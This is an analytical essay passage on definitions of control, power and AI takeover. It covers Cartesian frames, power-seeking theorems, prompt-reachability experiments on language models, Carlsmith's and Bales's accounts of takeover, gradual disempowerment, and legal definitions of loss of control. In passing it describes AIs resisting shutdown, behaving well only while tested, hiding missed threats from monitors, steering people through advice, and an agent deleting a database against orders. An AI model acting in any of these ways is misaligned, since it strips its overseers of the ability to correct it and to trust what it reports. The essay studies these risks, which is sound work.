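Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed a framework that starts from choices instead of inputs and allows for surprises, which the example of the robot on the track did not include. In *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), a frame is a table with a row for each option the agent has, a column for each way the environment might be, and the resulting world in each cell. A property of the world is a set of possible worlds, such as all those in which the robots are standing still. The agent can *ensure* a property if at least one row contains only worlds in that set, and can *prevent* it if at least one row contains none of them. It *controls* the property if it can do both.

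Suppose that the warehouse owner has a stop button and that the power might fail.

| | Power stays on | Power fails |
|---|---|---|
| Owner presses stop | Robots stand still | Robots stand still |
| Owner leaves the button alone | Robots move | Robots stand still |

The owner can ensure that the robots stand still, because the top row contains nothing else. He can't prevent it, because every row has a cell in which they stand still. So by Garrabrant's definition he doesn't control whether they stand still. A backup generator would remove the right-hand column and give him control. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant's first essay on the subject, makes the general point that an agent never loses control of anything when it gains an option or the environment loses one.

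Information can also add options. In Garrabrant's example, an agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather. It controls whether it has an umbrella, but not whether it has one exactly when it rains. If it can see the weather first, it gains two more rows, "carry it only in rain" and "carry it only in sun", and controls both. The dispatcher's sensors help the owner in the same way.

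A single bad column can remove all control. Garrabrant adds a possible meteor that strikes before the agent is born. Every row then contains the meteor, so the agent cannot prevent anything that it can ensure, and therefore controls nothing, however unlikely the meteor is. It can still ensure weaker properties, such as having an umbrella unless there is a meteor, and an analyst using the theory can assume that there is no meteor. This standard of control is much stricter than Shepherd's success rate, on which a dart player who usually hits has a good deal of control. It seems right for failures that must not happen even once, but for most other purposes it would leave people in control of almost nothing.

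Frames can also describe agents that act together. For example, *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats a company's departments as agents inside a larger agent. If a strongroom opens only when two managers both turn their keys, each manager can prevent it from opening, but neither can ensure that it opens. Together they can do both, so together they control it. How much control a person has therefore depends on where the analyst draws the line between the agent and its environment, and the environment often includes other people.

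### Power as an average over goals

Someone may control one property and have little influence over anything else. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a broader measure in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They represent a goal as a reward function, which gives every state a score. The power of a state is roughly how well an agent could do from there on average across a chosen range of reward functions, if it acted optimally for each one. This average does not depend on which goal the agent actually has.

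For example, suppose a robot chooses among loading bays, each with an independent random value between 0 and 1. The robot gets 0.5 on average in a corridor that leads to only one bay, 0.75 at a junction where it can pick the best of three, and about 0.94 if it can pick from 16. In general, the best of n bays is worth n/(n + 1) on average. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves results of this kind for a wide class of environments. States with more options have more power in a precise sense, and keeping options open tends to be optimal. An agent that is switched off has no options, so it would do better to stay on for most of the goals considered.

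The result depends heavily on the range of goals. In the loading-bay example, 16 options already give an average of 0.94 out of 1, so the target intruder would do nearly as well with 4 bits as the motor intruder would with 3,000. But if each goal scores one exact joint command as 1 and everything else as 0, and the 16 targets lead to 16 different joint commands, the target intruder succeeds on average in only 16 cases out of 2³⁰⁰⁰. Conclusions about AI need the same caution, because the theorems describe optimal behaviour for most goals in a mathematical range, and the goals that an AI system gets from training may not be typical of that range.

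### Reachable sets of language models

Since 2023, researchers have applied the idea of a reachable set to language models, where the state is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) treated the prompt as the input and asked which outputs some prompt could produce from a given starting text. They ruled out the trivial solution in which the controller writes the desired output himself.

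They tested three models that were modest by later standards, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and put prompts of up to 10 tokens in front of them, searching for one that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. When the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the article, they found such a prompt over 97% of the time. In a test on 25 passages, they chose the 75 tokens that the model ranked most likely and succeeded at least 85% of the time. When they chose tokens evenly from the whole ranking, from most to least likely, they succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7b. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

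Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so each token carries up to 16 bits. A ten-token prompt carries up to 160 bits, ten times what is needed to specify a single target token, yet in the last result the controller still failed more than half the time. Some of these failures may be due to the search, which can miss prompts that would work. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any search method, though only for a single self-attention layer, the part of a model where tokens exchange information. If the fixed text shifts the layer's output too far from the desired one, no prompt of k tokens can correct the shift. The threshold above which their proof rules out correction grows in proportion to k.

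All these experiments concerned one token of output. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, extended the method to whole conversations and distinguished two sets of results. The reachable set contains those that some sequence of user messages can produce from one particular opening. The controllable set contains those reachable from all openings or, in the version they measured, from at least 90% of them.

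Nobody can try every message, so these sets are estimated by sampling. The method sorts the possible results into N bins and runs m random conversations. If a random conversation lands in a given bin with probability at least p, the chance that all m conversations miss that bin is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. To keep the chance of missing any such bin to at most δ, it is enough to choose m so that N(1 − p)ᵐ ≤ δ. With 10 bins and p = δ = 0.05, 104 conversations are enough. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the model works.

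In the main experiment, a simulated user asked for a story with a formality level between 0 and 1. For up to five turns, the user said whether the latest story was too formal or too informal. None of the three small models tested (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) was fully controllable from instructions and feedback alone. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot, going from too formal to too informal, even though the feedback included both the requested and the actual level.

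Cheng and colleagues also measured whether a model produces the level that the user asked for, which full controllability doesn't guarantee. A model might cover every level of formality and still give 0.8 to someone who asked for 0.3. Larger models did better on both measures, but in a series of Qwen models the average error was still about 0.25 at 14 billion parameters, compared with 0.33 for choosing at random. Results also varied widely with the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request, while image generators could hardly control where an object appeared. The second measurement matters more for control through goals, because the target intruder wants her parcels to go to the depot she names, and full controllability only means that some setting would send them there.

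Cheng and colleagues stress that these results apply only to the tasks, openings and messages they sampled. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. A rare, cleverly chosen message, of the kind Bhargava and colleagues searched for, may still produce a result that never appeared in the sample. Sampling can show that ordinary users probably won't get a result, but it can't rule out that a determined attacker could. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) therefore go too far in *Controllable AI* when they say that no permitted sequence of messages could push Gemma3-4B to the levels it never reached.

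*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to steer a model, including prompting it, editing its parameters, and altering its activations, the internal signals it computes as it runs. Amo Alonso and Pavone place such methods in a hierarchy of four nested processes. From innermost to outermost, the model mixes information between tokens, passes it through layers, repeats this to build up an output, and exchanges outputs with the world. In the two innermost processes, an engineer can read the state and change it directly. In the outermost one, where AI agents operate, the state is hidden, so the controller can only send a message and observe some feature of the reply. The controller also can't predict how the world will respond to the message.

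The warehouse owner is in this position whenever he changes a target and watches the floor. Amo Alonso and Pavone conclude that control at this level should be the last line of defence, because the inner processes have already finished by the time anyone intervenes. They also note that engineers have so far designed controllers for one level at a time and have not combined them. A correction at one level can interfere with a controller at another.

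### When the controlled system responds strategically

Almost all of this mathematics assumes that the controlled system has fixed responses. This is reasonable for a robot on a track, but not for anything that can work out what its controller is doing.

Ashby's count assumes that the supervisor sees the fault before choosing a response. If a saboteur can instead see the supervisor's prepared response before choosing the fault, the saboteur can bring about any of the 12 outcomes in that response's column, and the minimum of 4 no longer applies.

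Kalman's test requires A and B to stay the same while the controller uses them. Suppose the owner finds that his packers fill more boxes on days when he pays them more, so he introduces a bonus for every box. The packers may start splitting each order between two boxes. The owner measured B correctly, but he did so before he introduced the bonus.

Measurements of a system can also be affected by how the system responds to being measured. A user can learn about later conversations from Cheng and colleagues' sampling only if the model behaves in them as it did in the sample. If a system recognised tests and behaved differently during them, the sample would no longer be a reliable guide, and running more tests of the same kind would not fix this. The problem is worst at the outermost of Amo Alonso and Pavone's levels, where the controller can observe only the system's own output.

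Having fewer options can even be an advantage when another agent reacts to them. When two lorries meet on a one-lane bridge, the driver who visibly can't reverse will probably get across first, because the other driver will back up. In a Cartesian frame, losing an option never lets an agent ensure anything new, and in the loading-bay example it could only lower the robot's power. Neither calculation includes a second agent who reacts to what the first can do.

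Garrabrant's definition of "ensure" accounts for strategic behaviour, because it covers everything the environment might do, including whatever a clever opponent would choose. But it holds only if the table lists all of the opponent's options, and an agent can ensure very few properties against a capable opponent. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) proposes a weaker relation, "manageability", in which an agent can ensure a property provided that other agents behave in particular ways, with a stated degree of certainty. This is closer to the control that people have over colleagues and institutions. The certainty is difficult to estimate, because the obvious evidence is how the other agents have behaved so far, and an agent that wanted its controller to be overconfident would behave well while the controller was collecting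 that evidence. Chin and colleagues leave situations with several strategic agents to further work.

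## What counts as an AI takeover

The provisional definition of takeover, a transfer of control without the old holders' consent, doesn't specify how much control has to change hands. A reader of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, raised this problem in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a thread that had begun by June 2014. He imagined a population in which a quarter want more public money for proposal A and three quarters for proposal B. A hidden AI prefers A, so A gets the money, and every similar decision also follows the AI's preference. The AI ensures that a vocal minority always supports its choice. Its parts are so scattered that nobody can point to a controller, and most people dismiss anyone who suspects one as a crackpot. The reader asked whether this AI had taken over the world.

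Another reader replied that control comes in degrees. One can measure an agent's control of a thing by comparing the states the thing would be in under each of the agent's possible decisions. A healthy woman has a great deal of control over her arm, because it goes up if she decides to raise it and stays down if she doesn't. But this reader counted only total control as taking over the world. By that standard, an AI has taken over if it *could* divert all the world's production to making paperclips, even if it never does, but not if it can only get a paperclip subsidy passed.

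This paperclip test is about the AI's reachable set, so it doesn't matter whether the AI would run every factory itself or give orders to the managers. The hidden AI probably fails the test, because it needs a minority on its side and would struggle to find one that supports turning every farm and hospital into a paperclip factory, unless it can talk people into anything. By this test, the AI could make every public decision for a century without having taken over, as long as it only wanted things that some people would support, so the test is too strict. A more sensible test is whether the AI gets its way whenever it disagrees with the majority, which the hidden AI easily passes.

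The thread began when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked how an AI on an internet-connected computer might gain command of physical resources. One contributor suggested blackmail with hidden pathogens and quoted the novel *Dune*: "He who can destroy a thing, controls a thing." Another contributor's example, the computer worm Stuxnet, suggests that being able to destroy something is not enough to control it. Stuxnet reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but its makers could not have used it to make Iran build bombs for them. In Garrabrant's terms, they could prevent some things but ensure very little. A blackmailer gains wider control only if the victims comply.

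Another suggestion was an AI that gives free advice. The advice is so good that people who follow it become richer and more powerful than people who don't, until nearly everyone follows it. This AI doesn't change people's goals but tells them what to do, which is the reverse of what the target intruder did to the dispatcher. It can still control a great deal, because most goals can be reached in several ways. If a mayor asks how to reduce congestion and five plans would work, the AI can recommend the one that puts its own software in every traffic light.

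### Power that an AI has but doesn't use

The older idea of a decisive strategic advantage also concerns what an AI could do, so an AI with this advantage might not control anything yet. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Carlsmith quotes, defines the advantage as an AI having technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

Carlsmith explains why the idea made the classic argument for AI takeover so simple. An AI deciding whether to seize power would normally have to consider how much it would gain, how likely it was to fail, how bad failure would be, and whether it objected to any of the steps, then compare all this with what it could get by behaving well. But if it could take over easily and in many different ways, it could ignore the risk of failure and choose a route it didn't object to. Even a small benefit from ruling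 the world would then be enough reason to do it. Carlsmith notes in a comment that it makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

Carlsmith thinks a single AI might gain such an advantage, especially if AI capabilities rise very quickly, but he doesn't think this is obvious, because other powerful AIs would already exist. He finds it harder to see how people could avoid what he calls a global vulnerability condition, in which they keep their power only because AIs choose not to take it, because efforts to restrict the AIs succeed, or through some mixture of the two. The threat could come from one AI, from several working together, or from many that act against people separately.

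In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that even his optimistic futures include a point at which AI systems acting together could disempower humanity. By then they run much of the infrastructure, do most of the law enforcement and monitor one another. He uses "takeover" to mean total human disempowerment, so these futures don't count as takeovers. They might count under a definition that requires only the ability to disempower humanity, even if no AI ever harmed anyone.

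Some philosophers would accept part of that conclusion. According to Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Philip Pettit holds that power over someone can amount to domination even if the holder never uses it. For example, someone whose master never gives an order is still a slave. Bales also cites Robert Sparrow, who argues that people should want to avoid being under AI power of this kind. Bales concentrates on power that AIs actively exercise, partly because he thinks the case of unused power is fairly clear. If AIs ran the armies and the economy and could ignore human interests, they would plausibly dominate people in Pettit's sense.

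It makes sense to keep the word "takeover" for power that AIs use, but people also have to plan for power that AIs could use. A government deciding whether to let AIs run its police force needs to know what they could do with it, because it may be unable to regain control of the police afterwards. It also needs to know whether the AIs could work together, because ten thousand separate systems might have enough combined power to overpower everyone but be unable to use it without coordinating.

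### Rogue AIs and law-abiding AIs

Carlsmith's definition of loss of control depends on how AIs get their power. Carlsmith calls an AI rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its motives or acquiring resources without permission. Loss of control occurs when rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and people are sidelined or dead. If rogue AIs control only part of civilisation, the loss is partial.

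This makes human intentions very important. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and it tries to, it hasn't gone rogue. A dictator's AI general that invades a neighbouring country as the dictator intended hasn't gone rogue either. It would go rogue if it then refused to give back command of the army. The general's obedience doesn't make the invasion any less harmful to the people of the invaded country. The distinction is still useful, because better training might prevent the general's mutiny but wouldn't stop an invasion the dictator intended.

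Carlsmith divides the methods for preventing rogue behaviour much as Yampolskiy does, into motivation control and option control. He illustrates option control with Bob, a contractor who wants to make money for himself. Bob's employer pays him for his work and doesn't give him access to the company bank account, and the law makes stealing a bad idea. These precautions work only if Bob isn't too good at hacking or avoiding detection.

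Motivation control is a form of control through goals. Option control belongs in the middle of the range, because Bob still decides how to do his job. Carlsmith complains that writers on AI have concentrated on the extremes: AIs that people could trust with any amount of power, and restrictions that would hold whatever the AI wanted. Societies use both kinds of control to prevent theft, by fitting locks and teaching children that stealing is wrong.

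A commenter on an earlier version of Carlsmith's essay asked about a scenario in which AIs never do anything rogue. The AIs have legal rights, obey the law, and gradually acquire most of the wealth and political power while pursuing strange goals, and humans continue to thrive. Carlsmith replied with his first-pass definition of takeover, which this scenario would meet, and said that humans would have been disempowered.

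Carlsmith treated whether a takeover is *bad* as a separate question. He called it bad if the AIs strongly violate human norms of cooperation, as they would by using violence or breaking the law, or if the resulting future has very little value. Even a peaceful takeover could therefore be bad. He added that the commenter's questions were pushing him to focus on uncooperative takeovers. In the later essay, which leaves out voluntary handovers, he argues that people working on alignment have too often confused the problem of stopping AIs from seeking power in unintended ways with that of making sure they use whatever power they have well.

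Those are different problems, but telling them apart depends on what counts as "voluntary". Carlsmith counts a transfer as voluntary only if nobody manipulated or coerced the people who made it. He admits that it can be hard to tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion, but thinks that preventing the flagrant cases would help a lot. The hidden AI in the LessWrong thread is dangerous because nothing it does is flagrant. It is also unclear whether a country acts voluntarily when it gives AIs command of its army because its rivals have already done so, since no AI has coerced it but it had little choice.

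### Why AIs could gain power without people losing it

Bales bases three forms of disempowerment on two senses of "power". Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, a definition he takes from the political scientist Robert Dahl. Power to do things is the capacity for a broad range of actions. Power over someone counts as domination only if it is illegitimate. A basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions has power over the players, but doesn't dominate them if they have agreed to it and the coach uses it for their good. Incapacitation is a loss of power to do things, in particular to build a flourishing life, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over its future.

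A simple argument for expecting all this is that when one party gains power another loses it, so if AIs gain power, people will lose it. Bales shows that the argument depends on mixing up power over someone with power to do things. Gaining power over someone does come at that person's expense, at least when the power is illegitimate. But a researcher who cures cancer gains power to do things by becoming rich, and her patients gain it too by getting well. The usual reason for expecting AIs to seek power is that things like money and technology help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek power to do things, which they might gain without anyone else losing any.

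An AI could still have reasons to seek power over people, such as to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. Bales points out that its abilities would have to fall within a "Goldilocks zone". If it were too weak, it couldn't overpower people, and if it were too strong, it would have little use for their labour and little to fear from their anger. Such a zone may not exist. Even within it, trade might serve the AI better than force, because people would fight back and might have other AIs as allies.

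People could also lose power as a side effect of what an AI does, without it ordering anyone to do anything. It might take resources they need or make the world harder to live in. An AI of any strength could do this, but for one AI to do enough damage to ruin people's lives, it would probably need what Bales calls broadly scoped goals. A trading system has such a goal if its task is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, but not if it only has to approve or reject one particular trade within a minute.

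The most radical outcomes therefore depend on many conditions besides AIs having a great deal of power. Bales ends with ten claims relevant to the case for expecting disempowerment, including that some AIs will have broadly scoped goals, that people won't be able to make those goals safe, that AIs will be more capable and more numerous than people, and that force will work better than cooperation. The case doesn't need all ten to be true, and disempowerment wouldn't be certain even if they were. Bales finds the existing arguments for them speculative and is sceptical of takeover. AI progress since he wrote has made the claims about capability and numbers much more plausible, but has strengthened the claim about force less.

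Disenfranchisement can also be mild. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The people on Earth have a say in almost nothing that civilisation does, though nobody dominates or incapacitates them. Bales leaves somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment.

### Shaping what people want

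An AI could also leave people in charge but change what they want. Bales cites the political theorist Steven Lukes for the idea that one can exercise power by shaping people's beliefs and preferences to fit one's own interests. In a note, Bales says that an AI that steered civilisation this way would not be disenfranchising people, although the case raises similar issues.

Bales's definition gives an odd result for the hidden AI. In the original story, three quarters of the people want B and get A, so they are disenfranchised. Suppose the AI instead does to them what the target intruder did to the dispatcher, and persuades them all to want A. Everyone now votes for A, the votes decide the spending, and by Bales's definition nobody is disenfranchised. But the AI's control is more secure, because nobody is left to object.

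It would be better to count people as disenfranchised when their decisions still matter but an AI determines what those decisions aim at. Bales's category of domination can already cover this case. These people do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, which is all Dahl's definition of power requires, and the AI dominates them if its influence was illegitimate.

But outside influences shape everyone's preferences. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. If all influence on preferences counted, every parent and teacher would be disenfranchising someone. The test from the false warning about the bridge applies here too. If the AI could have persuaded the voters to want B just as easily, it decided the outcome.

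### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI sought power. They think economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't work without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

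If AIs did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the security forces, the state would no longer depend on its people. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies and states toward this, since those that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't. Some remedies could make matters worse. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would rely on the state for money even though it no longer needed their work or taxes.

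Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for cases where people may grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AIs outcompete them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment may be hard to recognise as a warning. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task, so workers could be better off than ever shortly before they lose nearly everything.

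All this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner specified. Suppose every warehouse had an AI dispatcher that always met its target. Each owner would control his own dispatcher through its goal, but competition would limit the goals he could set, and an owner who chose less demanding targets for his staff might go out of business. Nobody would have set a goal for the economy as a whole. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents. Under the provisional definition, such a loss need not be a takeover, because there may be no new holder of control.

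Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would unfold so smoothly. He objects that this kind of scenario leaves out social conflict and includes feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down. People act on what they expect, as when depositors who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. They might react to AI in the same way, long before they had lost their influence. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, but answer that companies which profit from AI could use their money to influence both policy and public opinion. They also propose measures such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight, though they expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. They expect resistance to fail, but don't say how strong it would have to be to succeed. If Jedlička is right, gradual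 disempowerment is less likely, but that doesn't affect whether the concept makes sense.

Other critics question whether relative disempowerment would be so bad. Aristocrats lost much of their influence in the industrial revolution, they argue, but did not necessarily become poorer, and most other people eventually gained. Every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, but the law still protects them. People could live off their property, as many retired people do, and trade peacefully with AIs that had different aims. If AIs have interests that matter morally, a world where they flourish might even be better than one where people keep all the power.

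This is a good reply to the view that a smaller share of power is a disaster in itself, but it is much weaker if relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment. That depends on whether the law would keep protecting people. The law protects weak individuals today partly because police and judges need the same protection, and because the state needs those individuals to work and pay taxes. Neither reason would apply if AIs enforced the law and did the work. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that humans could become too weak to preserve their property rights. Bales suggests that people might still restrain AIs by keeping weapons destructive enough that attacking humans would not be worthwhile. Otherwise, peaceful coexistence would depend on whether humans had managed to give AIs the goal of respecting people's rights.

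### Total control of components and control through goals

Two extreme cases show how far the definitions differ. In one, an AI dictates every movement of every worker, official and soldier, and they obey because they fear it. In the other, an AI shapes what everyone wants and lets them pursue it in their own way.

| Definition | AI dictates every movement | AI shapes what everyone wants |
|---|---|---|
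| Ability to divert all production (*Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*) | Takeover | Takeover only if the AI could make people want anything at all |
| Decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom, quoted by Carlsmith) | The AI has already used its advantage | An advantage if persuasion is enough to dominate the world |
| Loss of control (Carlsmith) | Yes, unless the AI's user or designer intended it | Yes if the AI manipulated people and nobody intended it to; no if it persuaded them fairly |
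| AI takeover in the broad sense (Carlsmith) | Yes, even if the AI broke no laws | Yes, if shaping what people want counts as having power |
| Domination (Bales) | Yes | Yes, if the influence is illegitimate |
| Incapacitation (Bales) | Yes | Only if people lose the capacity to build good lives |
| Disenfranchisement (Bales) | Yes | No |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | A possible result, but not a necessary one | Possible through AI-made culture, even if no AI intends it |

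An observer could check most of the middle column by watching who gives the orders. To check the last column, he would also need to know what people would have wanted without the AI. For a vote on public spending, he could ask voters before the AI got involved. But someone who has had AI tutors and companions since early childhood may have no earlier preferences to compare with her current ones.

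## Definitions of losing control of AI

Laws and government reports define loss of control by things an inspector might be able to check, such as whether anyone can still switch a system off, because governments can't wait to find out what people would have wanted in a world without AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected these definitions and those used by researchers, and found no consensus. Some writers think people could lose control only to a superintelligence, whereas Stuart Russell thinks a "sufficiently capable machine" would be enough. Some count any loss of the ability to direct a system as loss of control, while others count only a loss that people have no clear way to reverse.

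Older industries use "loss of control" in several senses, and none provides a ready-made definition for AI. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, or that a drone's pilot can no longer command it. In the nuclear industry, it covers both a runaway chain reaction and a lost radioactive source. In defence, it can mean that an enemy has gained control of a weapon, which may still work perfectly. Most definitions written for AI do not clearly cover this kind of takeover.

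### Laws and official reports

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists the powers to direct, modify and shut down a model. Directing a model is mostly control through its goals, shutting it down is control of its components, and modifying it can be either. An engineer who retrains a model may change its goals, its abilities or both, and may not know which.

The Code, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, also lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication and "resistance to goal modification". A model with that last trait might go back to its old goals every time its developer restarted it. She could still shut it down, but she would have lost much of her power to direct and modify it. The Code's wording leaves unclear whether that would count as loss of control.

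The 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, sets a much higher bar, requiring that systems operate "outside of anyone's control", with "no clear path to regaining control". This definition doesn't distinguish control through goals from control of components, so it leaves unclear whether a developer controls a system that follows her orders but runs on computers she can no longer find. The report does distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI undermines people's control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for AI safety research, has almost the same definition but refers to "human control" instead of "anyone's". The difference would matter if one AI came to control another, because the second would be outside human control but arguably still under someone's.

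Stix and colleagues point out that the Code and the report also differ on when losses of control begin. Under the Code, losses of control arguably already happen, for instance when a coding assistant deletes a database after its user told it to change nothing. Under the report's definition, this would not count because the user can easily regain control.

California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must identify, respond to and report. The choice of definition matters in practice because, to comply, a company has to decide whether an event counts as loss of control while still responding to it.

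The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has the broadest official definition. It covers an AI system that acts against its instructions or programming, deviates from rules, alters its rules or safety constraints without authorisation, or operates beyond its intended scope. It also covers a system that pursues unintended goals, subverts oversight or shutdown, or is otherwise unpredictable in a way that harms humanity. The clause on unintended goals is about control through goals, and the clause on shutdown is about control of components. Most of the others concern rules and limits, which fall between these two kinds of control.

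Any one of these conditions is enough to meet the definition, and only the last mentions harm. Read literally, the definition includes a spell-checker that changes a surname after its user told it not to. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is, but loss of control in this sense is almost certain, so the department would learn nothing from estimating its likelihood.

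### Grading losses by their damage

Stix and colleagues try to solve this problem by grading losses of control instead of looking for a single definition. They based their grades on scenarios written by others. They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for passages that narrated in detail how events led to an outcome or argued in detail how an AI could cause one. They kept the scenarios that fitted at least one of the definitions in the Code, the Senate bill, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, which left 40. They then dropped every scenario too vague for them to estimate its economic cost, which left 12.

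Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Two involve disruption of critical infrastructure and two involve engineered pandemics. The remaining four are a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation. For about half of the scenarios, Stix and colleagues found an existing cost estimate for the same or a very similar disaster. They made rough calculations for the rest.

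Stix and colleagues placed the scenarios on a graph of severity against persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is both to stop the AI from doing more and to halt what it has already started. One can be easier than the other. For example, engineers might switch off an AI within a minute of its releasing a virus and still face a year of infections. But the scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes. Every scenario therefore lies on the graph's diagonal, and the second axis adds no information.

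The scale is logarithmic, with $1 at 0 and $550 trillion at 100. The least costly scenario, at $30 billion, scores about 71. Stix and colleagues set the point where loss of control begins using a threshold from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, in which a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, this is about $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. The $1 billion threshold was the highest economic threshold in the assessment, compared with $100 million for earthquakes and floods.

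Events below the line are "Deviation", which Stix and colleagues do not count as loss of control. Their examples are the deleted database and an AI agent that made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. "Bounded Loss of Control" is above the line and covers eight of the 12 scenarios. In these, people can eventually contain the damage, though perhaps at great cost. In one, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people take the systems offline while the AI resists. The four extinction scenarios make up "Strict Loss of Control", which is permanent and as severe as possible.

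Stix and colleagues argue for reading the EU's Code the same way, as excluding mere deviations. One reason they give is that none of the concrete scenarios fell below the line. This is weak evidence, because people who write about the future dangers of AI have little reason to describe a deleted database. A better reason they give is that the Code classes loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the European market, and a single unwanted purchase does not have such an impact.

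The top grade has a more serious problem. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because its effects are too uncertain for their method, whereas they note that extinction is easy to price. Suppose AIs permanently take over every important decision, and people live on in comfort without any say. This outcome can't be Bounded, because nobody can ever end it, and it doesn't fit Strict as they illustrate it, because everyone survives. If the economy grew faster under the AIs, the outcome would have no economic cost, and a government that relied on the scale would rank it below a $2 billion cyberattack. Yet Stix and colleagues set the upper boundary at existential catastrophe, which they describe as the point where humanity absolutely loses control over its future. By that description, permanent disempowerment belongs at the top of the scale beside extinction.

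Cost measures damage directly and control only indirectly. A program that nobody could delete, but that only played a tune at noon, would be entirely out of control and cost almost nothing. An AI that destroyed $2 billion of goods in ten minutes, but stopped as soon as an engineer told it to, would score 63 for persistence.

The practical advice from the taxonomy relies very little on goals. Researchers don't agree on which abilities or tendencies would let an AI cause a loss of control, so Stix and colleagues recommend limits on where people deploy it, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. In Carlsmith's terms, these are methods of option control. Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be a system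 with the wrong goals or a pure malfunction. Getting the goals right would not be enough, because a dispatcher with the right delivery target can still drive 1,000 robots into a wall if its map is corrupted.

### Control as staying within limits

Safety engineers studied how people lose control of complicated systems long before they studied AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies one of their methods, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), from a 2012 book by the engineer Nancy Leveson. In STAMP, a controller acts to keep a system within safety constraints and has lost control if the system violates them. An accident can therefore be a loss of control even if no machine has broken and no AI has resisted human control.

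In the paper's hypothetical example, an intelligence agency has an AI agent read the chats of suspected terrorists and flag any plan to set off a bomb. The loss the agency wants to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded place. The hazard, meaning the state that could lead to that loss, is an unidentified bomb plot. Control runs in a loop from the controller to the actuator, the controlled process, the sensor, and back to the controller.

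| Part | In the example | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Staff who oversee the monitoring | They misjudge the agent's error rate and leave it unchanged |
| Actuator | A person who updates the agent or changes which terms it flags | An update reaches the agent too late |
| Controlled process | The AI agent and the intelligence officer who receives its flags | The agent pursues goals other than the intended ones |
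| Sensor | People who check samples of the chats and compare the flags with threats known from other sources | The agent hides what it has missed |

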